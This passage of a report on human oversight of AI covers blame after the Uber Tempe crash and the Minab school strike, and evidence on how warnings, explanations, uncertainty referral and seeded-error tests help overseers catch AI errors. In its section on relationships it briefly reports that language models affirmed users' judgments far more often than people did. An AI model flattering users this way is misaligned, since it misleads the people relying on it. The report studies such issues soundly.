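|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | Vasquez | She was looking at her phone |
| A second person in the car | Uber | It had switched to one person per car about five months earlier |
| The Volvo's own emergency braking | Uber | It had turned this off to avoid radar interference |
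| Software that allows for jaywalking | Uber | It added this after the crash |
| Checking that drivers paid attention | Uber | Supervisors rarely looked at the in-car videos |
| Reviewing test plans in advance | Arizona | The state had no safety-focused approval process |

In Uber's own simulation, a later version of the software started braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided Herzberg.

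The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing one. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk after taking drugs that can impair judgment. The agency determines causes but doesn't assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (WAMC, *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car*, 2019) but gave no reasons (Jones Day, 2019). Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (Arizona State Law Journal, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation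 (Billeaud and Snow, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023).

The case only partly fits Elish's description. Vasquez couldn't change the software or the staffing, but she could have watched the road, and that would probably have prevented the crash. The better evidence for a moral crumple zone is that only she was prosecuted, although Uber controlled most of the safeguards. But the prosecutor didn't explain why Uber wasn't charged, so we can't tell whether they thought Uber had behaved acceptably or just couldn't prove a crime.

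### The argument from control

The case for blaming the people who design an overseer's job can be set out in five steps:

1. People deserve blame for failing to prevent a harm only if they had the power to prevent it, and either knew enough to do so or could reasonably have found out.
2. Some overseers lack that power or knowledge.
3. Those overseers don't deserve blame for the errors they miss.
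4. The people who designed their jobs chose how much time, information and authority to give them, and could have foreseen the result.
5. So those people deserve blame.

The first step is close to the view of Sterz and colleagues, described earlier, that moral responsibility depends on power, knowledge and self-control.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Excusing the overseer doesn't automatically make someone else guilty, because designers also need power and knowledge to deserve blame. If a hospital tested its review process carefully and an unforeseeable fault still got through, perhaps nobody deserves blame, though the hospital may still owe the patient compensation. Dozens of people may also have worked on the design, none of them with much influence. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whom Elish cites, calls this "the problem of many hands".

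Uber could have foreseen what happened in Tempe. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it had caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phone use, even though it seldom checked. The NTSB also points out that researchers had known for decades that people are bad at watching for a machine's failures.

**Overseers who neglect the job.** Vasquez didn't know that Herzberg was on the road, but only because she wasn't looking. That is why the first step has to cover what people could reasonably have found out. Uber's failings don't remove her blame, since two parties can both deserve serious blame for the same death. They may lessen it if almost anyone in her position would have lost concentration, but streaming a show for the whole trip is much worse than losing concentration.

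**Overseers who accepted the job.** Suppose a radiologist agrees to check 300 scans an hour, which gives her 12 seconds for each, too little to check them properly. If she knew that, she deserves some blame for taking the job and for letting patients think that somebody had checked their scans properly. Similarly, a driver who falls asleep at the wheel can't control the car when it crashes but could have stopped an hour earlier. The radiologist deserves much less blame if her employer told her that 12 seconds was plenty and she had no way to know better.

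**Overseers who could have refused.** The power to refuse matters only to the extent that refusing would have helped and wouldn't have required too great a sacrifice. A temporary worker whose employer would replace her the next morning has very little of this power. Most overseers have more, though less than a head of department who could have suspended the AI, and can at least tell someone in writing that they can't do the job properly. If the person they tell could fix the problem but doesn't, that person carries most of the blame for the errors that follow.

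### How responsibility spreads

When several people or organisations share the work, each may reasonably believe that another is dealing with a risk.

This can happen between a provider and a deployer. Suppose an AI works well on the scanners its provider tested, and a hospital then buys a different model. The provider doesn't know about the new scanner, and the hospital doesn't know that it can make the AI less accurate. Under the argument from control, most of the blame for the resulting errors falls on the provider if its instructions didn't mention the limitation, and on the hospital if they did and nobody acted on them. The radiologist who reads the scans may have had no way to find out about the new scanner or the AI's limitation.

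The hiring example in Gaube and colleagues shows how responsibility can spread inside one organisation. An AI transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100%. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and that can lower their scores. Three people have oversight duties:

| Overseer | What they watch | What they can do |
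|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | Audio quality and transcription errors for each applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Technician | Accuracy and fairness measures across many applicants | Warn the others or stop the AI |
| Compliance officer | Whether reported problems are fairness issues | Warn the others, stop the AI or propose a solution |

The roles Gaube and colleagues describe suggest one way responsibility could diffuse between two of these overseers, though the paper doesn't spell it out. The technician and the compliance officer can both stop the AI, and the instructions let each decide when. The technician might see a worrying gap between groups and wait for the compliance officer to decide whether it is unfair, while the compliance officer waits for a report. Meanwhile, the manager may be ignoring bad scores one at a time, under pressure to fill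 the job quickly. Gaube and colleagues conclude that the organisation needs clearer roles and accountability.

Two reviewers who check the same outputs can also rely on each other too much. Suppose a careful reviewer working alone catches 70% of errors. If two reviewers each relax because the other is there, and each catches only 45%, together they catch about 70% (assuming they miss errors independently). The organisation then pays for a second reviewer without catching more errors. When an error gets through, each reviewer can say that the other should have caught it, but that is a weak excuse unless the organisation had told that reviewer to treat the other as the main check.

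Responsibility can also become unclear when an AI recommends a decision and a person signs off on it. The provider can say that its AI only gives advice, while the person can say that they followed the AI. Elish describes a 2015 Tesla proposal for a car driving itself to change lanes only after the driver confirmed with the turn signal. The car would choose the manoeuvre, but the driver's confirmation would make it the driver's decision. That seems fair if the driver has time to check the mirrors, but much less fair if confirming is a formality.

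### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck a primary school in Minab, Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). More than 120 of the dead were reportedly children.

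The US military used Maven, an AI-based targeting system from the software company Palantir. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the Iranian school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation, in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. The headline is overstated, because the Pentagon has published no conclusion. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) adds that people ignored warnings.

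Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true even if the press reports are right, because software that correctly processes an old record of a building can still recommend a school as a target. Elish similarly argues that the automation at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 largely worked as designed, and that the accidents came from how machines, people and organisations interacted.

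Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic, at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision at Minab, but neither man claims to have seen that decision being made.

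If they are right, Maven didn't launch the missiles by itself, and there is someone whom investigators can ask for reasons. But that doesn't settle who is to blame, which depends on what the person knew and could have done:

| What an inquiry might find | Who would deserve most of the blame |
|---|---|
| The approver knew it was a school and went ahead | The approver |
| The approver had the time and means to check but didn't | The approver, and commanders if they tolerated this |
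| Somebody warned that it was a school, but the warning never reached the approver | Whoever failed to pass it on |
| The approver saw only outdated information and had no time to question it | Those who maintained the data and designed the process |

We can't tell from the pace of the campaign which of these is true. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That would be far too fast for one person to check, but 20 teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour for each target, and planners may have chosen many targets well in advance.

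Saying that "a human makes the final decision" can reassure people that someone exercised judgment when that person had nothing reliable to judge by. It can also shift blame to the approver and away from those responsible for the data, software and staffing. But a commander who chooses to rely on Maven is still responsible for that choice and can't shift all the blame to them.

So far nobody has had to explain the decision publicly. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike but hasn't released the results, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, but that the military hasn't officially acknowledged responsibility.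 These changes may prevent another such strike without giving the families an explanation for this one.

### The case for a named person

If blame shifts to the organisation and no individual has to answer for a decision, overseers have less reason to be careful, and people who are harmed may have nobody to question. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines can't answer to society in a way that serves justice.

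In *Effective human oversight in Artificial Intelligence*, a bachelor's thesis that reviews earlier research, Jauhiainen (2025) argues that holding overseers accountable makes them process information more thoroughly and perform better. Experiments give this some support. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people showed less automation bias when made accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

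In an earlier flight-simulator experiment, however, making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation Bias*, 1998). Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But they may have been more careful to begin with, so this doesn't show that an employer can get the same effect by telling someone they are responsible.

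Uber could fire its drivers for using a phone, and it had fired nine people for it before the crash. The rule may have deterred others, but it didn't stop Vasquez, whose supervisor apparently never reviewed her videos. A threat of punishment probably does little if people don't expect to be caught.

What overseers are held accountable for also affects how they treat the AI's outputs. If a hospital blames doctors only for the AI errors they miss, their safest course is to override the AI whenever they have any doubt, so they will override many correct outputs. If they have to justify only their overrides, their safest course is to accept what the AI says. Holding them accountable for the accuracy of the final decision avoids both incentives. But if they can't tell the AI's errors from its correct outputs, even this kind of accountability will mostly make them anxious.

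An organisation can name someone to answer for an error without putting all the blame on that person. The radiologist can explain what she saw on the scan and why she accepted the AI's answer. A named manager with the power to change her working conditions should have to explain why the radiologist had only 12 seconds to look at the scan.

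## Which changes help overseers catch more errors?

Overseers probably catch more errors when someone tells them which outputs are doubtful, and when they can spend their time on fewer, better-chosen cases. Explanations of the AI's reasoning and general warnings have mixed results. Organisational changes such as protected time make sense, but there is little direct evidence of how much they help.

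A good test of any change has to include cases where the AI is right, because overseers who simply override more often also reject more correct outputs.

### Uncertainty signals and sets of answers

The simplest change to the display is to show the AI's confidence in each output, so that overseers can spend more time on the doubtful ones. This works only if confidence is lower when the output is wrong, which is often not the case for current language models.

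Conformal prediction, described earlier, refers a case to a person unless the AI's list of possible answers contains exactly one. Suppose a hospital has 999 old scans with known diagnoses. For each scan, it records the probability the AI gave to the correct diagnosis. It then chooses the cut-off that 950 of those 999 probabilities meet or exceed, say 12%. For a new scan, the AI lists every diagnosis it gives a probability of at least 12%. If new scans resemble the old ones, the list will include the correct diagnosis at least 95% of the time.

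The 95% is an average over all scans. The list might include the correct diagnosis 99% of the time for common conditions but 70% for a rare one. The guarantee also no longer holds if the hospital buys a different scanner. A hospital that uses this method therefore still needs to check some of the cases the system decides alone.

### Explanations

An explanation can help an overseer notice that the AI has relied on the wrong evidence, such as a harmless shadow on a scan, but it can also just make the AI's answer more convincing.

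*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave their own answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change theirs. The researchers had tampered with some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI most.

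On average, participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one once and corrected a wrong answer only 0.6 times, so the advice made them slightly less accurate. Those who found the AI more transparent tended to trust it more and to hold it more responsible for the outcome. Participants with either attitude also tended to follow more of its wrong advice, but not clearly more of its correct advice.

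Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can encourage people to rely on an AI too much, but their evidence is fairly weak. They assigned the explanations at random, but measured trust and responsibility in a survey after the task. By then, people who had often followed the AI may have said they trusted it in order to justify what they had done. The correlation between seeing explanations and following wrong advice was only about 0.1, which could easily be chance with 200 people. The correlation with following correct advice was even smaller (0.04), so the study doesn't show that explanations helped either.

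Doctors' preferences are also a poor guide to which explanations work. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 clinicians diagnose lung conditions with an AI whose explanations came in four formats. Clinicians gave highlighted text the highest ratings for trust and preference, while decision trees took the least mental effort and flowcharts took the longest. Accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. But the clinicians were right in more than 95% of cases even when the AI was less reliable, so no format had much room to help, and the study did not compare the formats with having no explanation.

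Other studies are more favourable. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 34 studies that examined clinicians' decision-making, of which 23 reported a positive effect and only one a negative effect. Trust also increased in 24 of 33 studies, but more trust is an improvement only when the AI deserves it. Only six studies examined safety, of which two reported a positive effect and two a negative effect.

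The effect of an explanation seems to depend heavily on who reads it. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice about skin conditions on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, advice with explanations from a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale. Medical students were more easily misled than experienced doctors. Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against what they know, while less experienced people treat it as part of the evidence.

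If those figures are percentage points, explained advice raises lay people's accuracy on average whenever the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. An organisation could therefore truthfully report that explained advice had made its staff more accurate, even though the advice had also made them worse at catching the AI's errors.

### Whether the AI answers first

Overseers who record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer can't anchor on it. Columbia University reports that people in the dermatology study deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first. Even physicians did this, particularly when the answer came with an explanation from a language model.

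People who defer less aren't necessarily more accurate, because they may also ignore more good advice. In the heart-sound experiment described earlier, judging first made no overall difference to accuracy. It probably helps most when overseers are good at the task and willing to stand by their first answer.

This method also saves little work, because the overseer has to do the whole task every time. The extra work may be justified for high-stakes decisions, but it would defeat the purpose of an AI that a university bought to halve its marking time.

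### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

The easiest change is to warn overseers that the AI can be wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments with university students and people recruited online. Participants classified pictures of tissue as diseased or healthy, depending on whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI labelled 60 of the pictures and mislabelled all ten of one type. The table shows how often participants misclassified those ten.

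| Participants | No warning | Warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 students | 29% | 13% if told "20% wrong", 20% if told "80% correct" | Not tested |
| 198 people online | 30% | 17% | Not tested |
| 243 people online | 35% | 32% | 4% |

In the first experiment, stating the AI's error rate seemed to work better than stating its accuracy, though the difference could be due to chance. The other two experiments gave the same general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The warning cut errors by more than 40% in one and hardly at all in the other. Together, their results suggest a reduction of eight or nine percentage points. Even so, in the last experiment, people who had been warned made eight times as many of these errors as people who worked without the AI.

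Participants also learned to make the AI's mistake themselves. After the researchers switched the AI off in the last experiment, people who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of the type of picture it had mislabelled, compared with 15% for those who had a warning and 6% for those who had never seen the AI's labels. The difference between the groups with and without a warning wasn't statistically significant. If professionals learn an AI's errors in the same way, they may become less able to recognise them the longer they work with it.

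In the first experiment, participants who received no warning accepted much of the AI's bad advice, even though they estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. A belief that the AI was nearly perfect therefore doesn't explain why they followed it.

The warnings didn't make participants reject more of the AI's correct labels, but correct labels were easy to recognize in this task. In a harder task, a warning that applies to every output doesn't help overseers identify which ones to doubt, so they may override more correct outputs as well as catch more errors. Vicente and Matute also cite an experiment in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

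### Warnings about a particular case

A warning about a particular output gives the overseer more information. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested such a warning in a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 2026). Each physician assessed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the patients.

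One group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests, along with an accuracy score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The score was an average from three language models of different families. Qazi and colleagues report that the second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the first on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

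In the same team's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points. The nudge therefore seems to have made a worthwhile difference, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six patients. If it came entirely from the three patients for whom the advice was flawed, the gain for those three was about 15 points, but some of it may have come from physicians making better use of good advice.

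Because the physicians saw both cues together, the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, since the benchmark result was the same for every patient. But it may work less well in practice. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, other models may share it and give it a green light, which could make the doctor less careful than they would be without the light.

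We can't tell from these experiments whether experts or lay people benefit more from warnings, and no study seems to have given both groups the same warning. The lay participants could do their task almost perfectly without AI, so they mainly needed a reason to trust what they saw. The physicians had harder cases and probably needed to know where to look.

The two physician trials also can't show how much training helps, because every participant had received some. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot of a lecture and a chatbot exercise for second-year medical students, and notes that there has been little evaluation of such risks in early medical training. Practice with feedback on a particular AI's errors seems more promising than a general course, since it could teach overseers which outputs to doubt.

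### Checking fewer cases more carefully

Reviewers can sometimes remove more errors by checking fewer outputs. Suppose an AI makes 400 errors in 10,000 outputs, and reviewers have 100 hours. If they spend 36 seconds on every output, they catch 30% of the errors, or 120. If they instead spend three minutes on each of the 2,000 outputs the AI is least sure of, which contain 70% of its errors, they catch 80% of those, or 224. Suppose they also wrongly override 3% of the correct outputs they see. They then introduce 288 new errors if they check everything, but about 52 if they check only the 2,000.

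| | Check all 10,000 | Check a random 2,000 | Check the least certain 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors among those checked | 400 | 80 | 280 |
| Errors corrected | 120 | 64 | 224 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 288 | 58 | 52 |
| Errors remaining | 568 | 394 | 228 |

In this example, hurried checks of every output leave more errors than no review, while careful checks of only the least certain outputs remove over 40% of the errors. Referring the least certain outputs is better than choosing at random only if the AI tends to be less certain when it is wrong. Uncertain cases are also harder to judge, so reviewers may wrongly change more than 3% of the correct ones, but referral still reduces errors in this example if they wrongly change less than 13%.

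Random checks remove few errors here, but they can reveal mistakes that the AI makes confidently.

### A field trial of a new division of work

The best evidence for redistributing experts' attention comes from MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist instead of the usual two, kept two for high-risk ones, and highlighted suspicious areas, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Radiologists therefore read less and gave the most attention to the women most likely to have cancer.

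*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so AI support did not raise the rate of false alarms.

The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds, and they did. News reports also said that AI reduced these cancers by 12%, which overstates the evidence because the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

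Radiologists with AI support found 338 cancers at screening, 76 more than the 262 found in the standard group. But the AI-supported group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings (82 against 93). Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may save some women's lives, but it may also lead to treatment for cancers that would never have harmed them.

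MASAI tested the whole arrangement together, so it can't show how much of the result came from assigning one or two readers and how much from the highlighting. It also doesn't report how often radiologists caught the AI's errors. ecancer notes that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography device in one country, and that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the results don't support letting the AI clear women by itself.

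### Unaided practice and limits on workload

An employer can set some cases aside for experts to handle without AI. This should help them keep their skills, and it lets the employer measure how well they perform unaided. No one knows how much practice is enough. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study still worked without AI on some days. If AI caused the fall in their detection rate, that much unaided work wasn't enough to prevent it.

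Having doctors work without AI can also harm patients. If doctors are right 80% of the time alone and 90% with AI, they will make about five more errors in 50 cases without it. A hospital could avoid some of these errors by showing doctors the AI's answer after they have recorded their own, but before anyone acts on it. The main downside would then be the extra time this takes doctors.

Workload limits are meant to prevent fatigue. Claude Code's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but researchers would have to randomly assign people to short and long sessions to find out whether shorter sessions would help. A limit also means hiring more reviewers or checking fewer outputs, so it works best with a good way of choosing which outputs to check.

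### Time, authority and records

Better displays and better-chosen cases don't help if the employer leaves overseers unable to act on what they find. Leiden University (2026) describes a chapter by Melanie Fink that groups the AI Act's requirements for effective oversight under the overseer's authority, their understanding of the system, and their work environment. Employers largely control the overseer's authority and work environment.

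Protected time lets overseers investigate a doubtful case without missing a target. The employer has to leave this time out of productivity figures, or staff will use it to catch up on other work. The authority to stop a system lets one person end a run of errors instead of correcting them one by one. Overseers also need a fallback, because a doctor will hesitate to switch off an AI if doing so fills up the waiting room. A mistaken stop also causes problems, so an organisation might let any overseer pause the AI for a few hours but require a manager's approval for a longer suspension.

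A useful log of overrides records the AI's output, the overseer's decision, the reason for any change and, where possible, the answer that turned out to be correct. As noted earlier, having to explain only overrides encourages overseers to accept the AI's answer. Matschak and colleagues suggest instead that users should justify abandoning their own judgment for the AI's. Asking for the same short note whether overseers accept or override the AI's answer would avoid favouring one choice, though it would take longer.

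A log is of little use unless it reaches someone who can fix the AI. Reviewers therefore need a named contact at the provider. They should also hear what happened to their reports, or they may stop sending them. The drawback is that developers have to spend time on mistaken reports.

The evidence for measures such as protected time and a direct line to developers comes mostly from individual cases. In Michigan, for example, staff reports led the unemployment agency to stop automatic fraud decisions. Such cases show that a reporting channel can work, but not how often it does. A health service could test this by giving staff at a random half of its hospitals protected time or a direct line to developers, then comparing how many errors reach patients in each half.

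### Designing for overseers who fail

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) argues that institutions should assume their overseers will sometimes lack competence or have bad incentives. Laux takes the idea from Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy because elections, independent courts and the division of powers limit the harm that a bad official can do. Oversight of AI should similarly limit the harm that a bad overseer can do.

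Laux distinguishes "first-degree" overseers, whose judgment helps to determine the original decision, from "second-degree" overseers, who review or correct it afterwards. A doctor who uses an AI's diagnosis is in the first group, and an auditor or appeals board is in the second. (Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, take up this distinction in a later paper.) He proposes six principles, mainly for public institutions:

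| Principle | What it means for oversight | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | An agency explains why it uses the AI and gives evidence that the oversight works | People may not agree on what counts as a good result, such as a fair decision |
| Periodical mandates | Auditors rotate, so they don't depend on pleasing one client | New auditors have less experience |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide together | Groups can amplify their members' errors |
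| Limited competence of institutions | Oversight bodies check one another's power | Power may pass to a less expert body |
| Justiciability and accountability | People can complain, appeal or go to court | They need to know how the oversight failed |
| Transparency | The public can see whether a person is really involved and how well they perform | Lay people must be able to understand the information |

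Laux expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives, but is less certain that all of them will make overseers more competent. He offers them as a framework and doesn't test them.

The AI Act requires two people to confirm a remote biometric match. Laux argues that a third person should be added if the aim is to improve competence, because two people are almost always too few to benefit from pooling their judgments. Suppose each person confirms 90% of genuine matches and 10% of false ones, independently of the others. If two people must both agree, they confirm 81% of genuine matches and 1% of false ones. If a majority of three is enough, the group confirms 97% of genuine matches but also 2.8% of false ones. The third person improves overall accuracy if most matches are genuine, but the two-person rule may be better where a false match could lead to an innocent person's arrest.

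### Relationships around the system

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that oversight depends on relationships between people as well as on how one person interacts with an AI. In her view, professionals build and maintain their expertise by working with others, so an overseer who works alone with an AI may gradually lose the ability to judge it.

Banks discusses three relationships, the first of which is between the professionals who use the AI. An AI's risk scores or fluent text can seem certain, so a doctor may no longer ask a colleague about a difficult case. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. Someone who gets used to this affirmation may become less willing to hear a colleague's criticism. Banks therefore thinks that professionals should maintain their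 relationships even when, or especially when, they involve conflict.

Professionals also need to work with developers. Developers can study workplaces to learn how people actually use the AI, and professionals can help correct data and monitor the model. Finally, overseers need relationships with the people their decisions affect. A benefits officer who speaks to an applicant may learn something missing from the AI's data, such as why the applicant's income suddenly changed.

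Banks's argument is plausible and fits the exam markers' wish to discuss strange answers with colleagues. But she doesn't show that closer relationships increase the share of errors caught, and they could sometimes reduce it. A reviewer may check less carefully because a trusted colleague has already looked, or may hesitate to report a fault to a developer who has become a friend.

Rotating people breaks up the relationships Banks wants to preserve, but she is mainly concerned with people who use and develop the AI, while Laux proposes rotation for outside auditors. A hospital could follow both proposals by keeping the same radiologists and developers working together for years and changing its auditors regularly.

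## How can an organisation show that its oversight works?

An organisation can show that its oversight works by testing its overseers on cases where it already knows the right answer, including some that the AI gets wrong. The test has to show that overseers and AI together do less harm than the AI alone, and less than people did before they had the AI. Organisations often offer weaker evidence, such as how often staff override the AI, and no EU or UK rule yet clearly requires stronger evidence.

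### Why override rates and training records prove little

Suppose staff override 200 of an AI's 10,000 outputs, or 2%. Very good oversight could produce that figure, and so could very bad oversight:

| AI's errors | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Overrides | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (2%) | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 200 | 0 | 200 | 800 |
| 100 (1%) | 0 | 200 | 200 | 300 |

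The override rate becomes informative once the organisation knows how often the AI is wrong. If the AI errs in 10% of cases and staff override 2% of its outputs, they can't be catching more than a fifth of its errors. To find the error rate, someone has to re-examine a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output or the overseer's decision. The sample must include outputs that the overseer accepted, because the missed errors are among them.

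The EDPS reports an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, which the EDPS considers a reason to question how independent their judgment was. But officers might agree with the system just as often if they rated each case before seeing its rating, and an auditor could test this by asking them to do so.

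Training records show that someone attended a course, but not that they do what it taught. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes a hiring manager whose software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but concentrates on green candidates and only glances at red ones before rejecting them. Although the manager clicks the button for each rejection, the ICO treats these as automated decisions.

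Time logs are more useful for detecting sham checks than for proving that a check was careful. A reviewer who approves a ten-page file in two seconds hasn't read it. But in the circuit-board experiment described earlier, people who inspected boards that a robot had already checked spent about as long looking as people who worked alone, and still missed more defects.

### Designing a test

For the AI that checks head scans for bleeding, the hospital first has to decide which harm oversight should reduce. If it counts all errors equally, radiologists could score well by preventing unnecessary follow-up scans while missing bleeds.

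The hospital then needs old scans with a diagnosis that later tests confirmed. One group of radiologists reads half the scans with the AI and the other half without it, and a second group does the reverse. Nobody reads the same scan twice, but the hospital can compare the AI alone, radiologists alone, and the two together on the same set of scans. If radiologists with the AI do worse than the AI alone, their review adds errors. If they do worse than radiologists alone, patients were better off without the AI.

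Such a test is harder when the AI is accurate, because there are few mistakes to catch. If the AI is wrong about 5% of scans, 600 scans contain only about 30 errors. The hospital can add seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases, for instance by changing the AI's answer on scans it got right. The hospital should record the catch rate, the wrongful override rate and the time per scan.

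The radiologists will probably do better when tested in a quiet room with no deadline than they do at work. Claude Code's testers did much worse late in a session, so a short test would have overstated how well they did overall. The hospital should therefore repeat the test during ordinary shifts, with the usual interruptions and targets, and again after replacing the AI, since reviewers may treat a new system's outputs differently.

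The organisation also needs to set a pass mark before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever it gets. Suppose that out of 10,000 scans, radiologists alone get 400 wrong and the AI alone gets 500 wrong. If radiologists wrongly override 1% of the AI's 9,500 correct outputs, they add 95 errors. To make no more than the 400 errors they make alone, they must correct at least 195 of the AI's 500 errors, a catch rate of 39%. The hospital might decide not to use the AI unless the catch rate is above 40%.

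### How many seeded errors are enough?

If radiologists catch 15 of 30 seeded errors, their measured catch rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 67%. Their true catch rate could easily be below the 40% that the hospital requires. If they catch 150 of 300, the interval is about 44% to 56%, and they pass because all of it is above 40%. Using ten times as many errors makes the interval about a third as wide, because its width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of errors.

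Small tests also make good oversight hard to recognise. If the hospital wants the whole confidence interval for the detection rate to be above 40%, radiologists have to catch 18 errors in a test with 30 (60%), but only 137 in a test with 300 (46%).

Measuring the wrongful override rate takes even more cases, because small changes in it have large effects. If radiologists wrongly override 3 of 300 correct outputs, the measured rate is 1%, with a confidence interval from about 0.3% to 2.9%. At 2.9%, they would add about 275 errors in 10,000 scans, compared with 95 at 1%. They would then need to catch 75% of the AI's errors, rather than 39%, to do as well as they do without the AI.

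These intervals are also accurate only if every result is independent. If ten radiologists each judge the same 30 errors, the hospital has 300 results but only ten people and 30 errors, so the uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest. Even if the average catch rate is 50%, five radiologists might catch 80% of the errors and the other five only 20%, so a patient's safety would depend on which radiologist reads the scan.

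### Planting errors in real work

Airport security already plants test cases during normal shifts. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images of bags at unpredictable moments. Screeners immediately learn whether they caught or missed each one. The EDPS recommends it mainly for keeping people alert, but the results also show what share of the fictional threats each screener catches.

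**Realism.** Planted errors may be easier to catch than the ones an AI makes itself. A hospital can reduce this problem by reusing real AI errors that later tests revealed.

Errors also have to be about as rare as they are in real work, because people find rare things harder to spot. If 1% of outputs contain a planted error, the hospital needs 30,000 scans to include 300 planted errors. A department that reads 500 scans a day would take two months. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may help radiologists catch real ones. The measured catch rate may then apply only while the planting continues.

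Reviewers and managers can game a test that uses planted errors. Reviewers may learn to recognise the errors, perhaps because they always arrive on a Monday, and check only those carefully. If a bonus depends on how many they catch, they can also earn it by overriding the AI more often, so wrongful overrides have to count against them. Managers who want a good result may choose easy errors or warn staff about the test. An outside auditor who chooses the errors and keeps the timing secret can prevent some of this.

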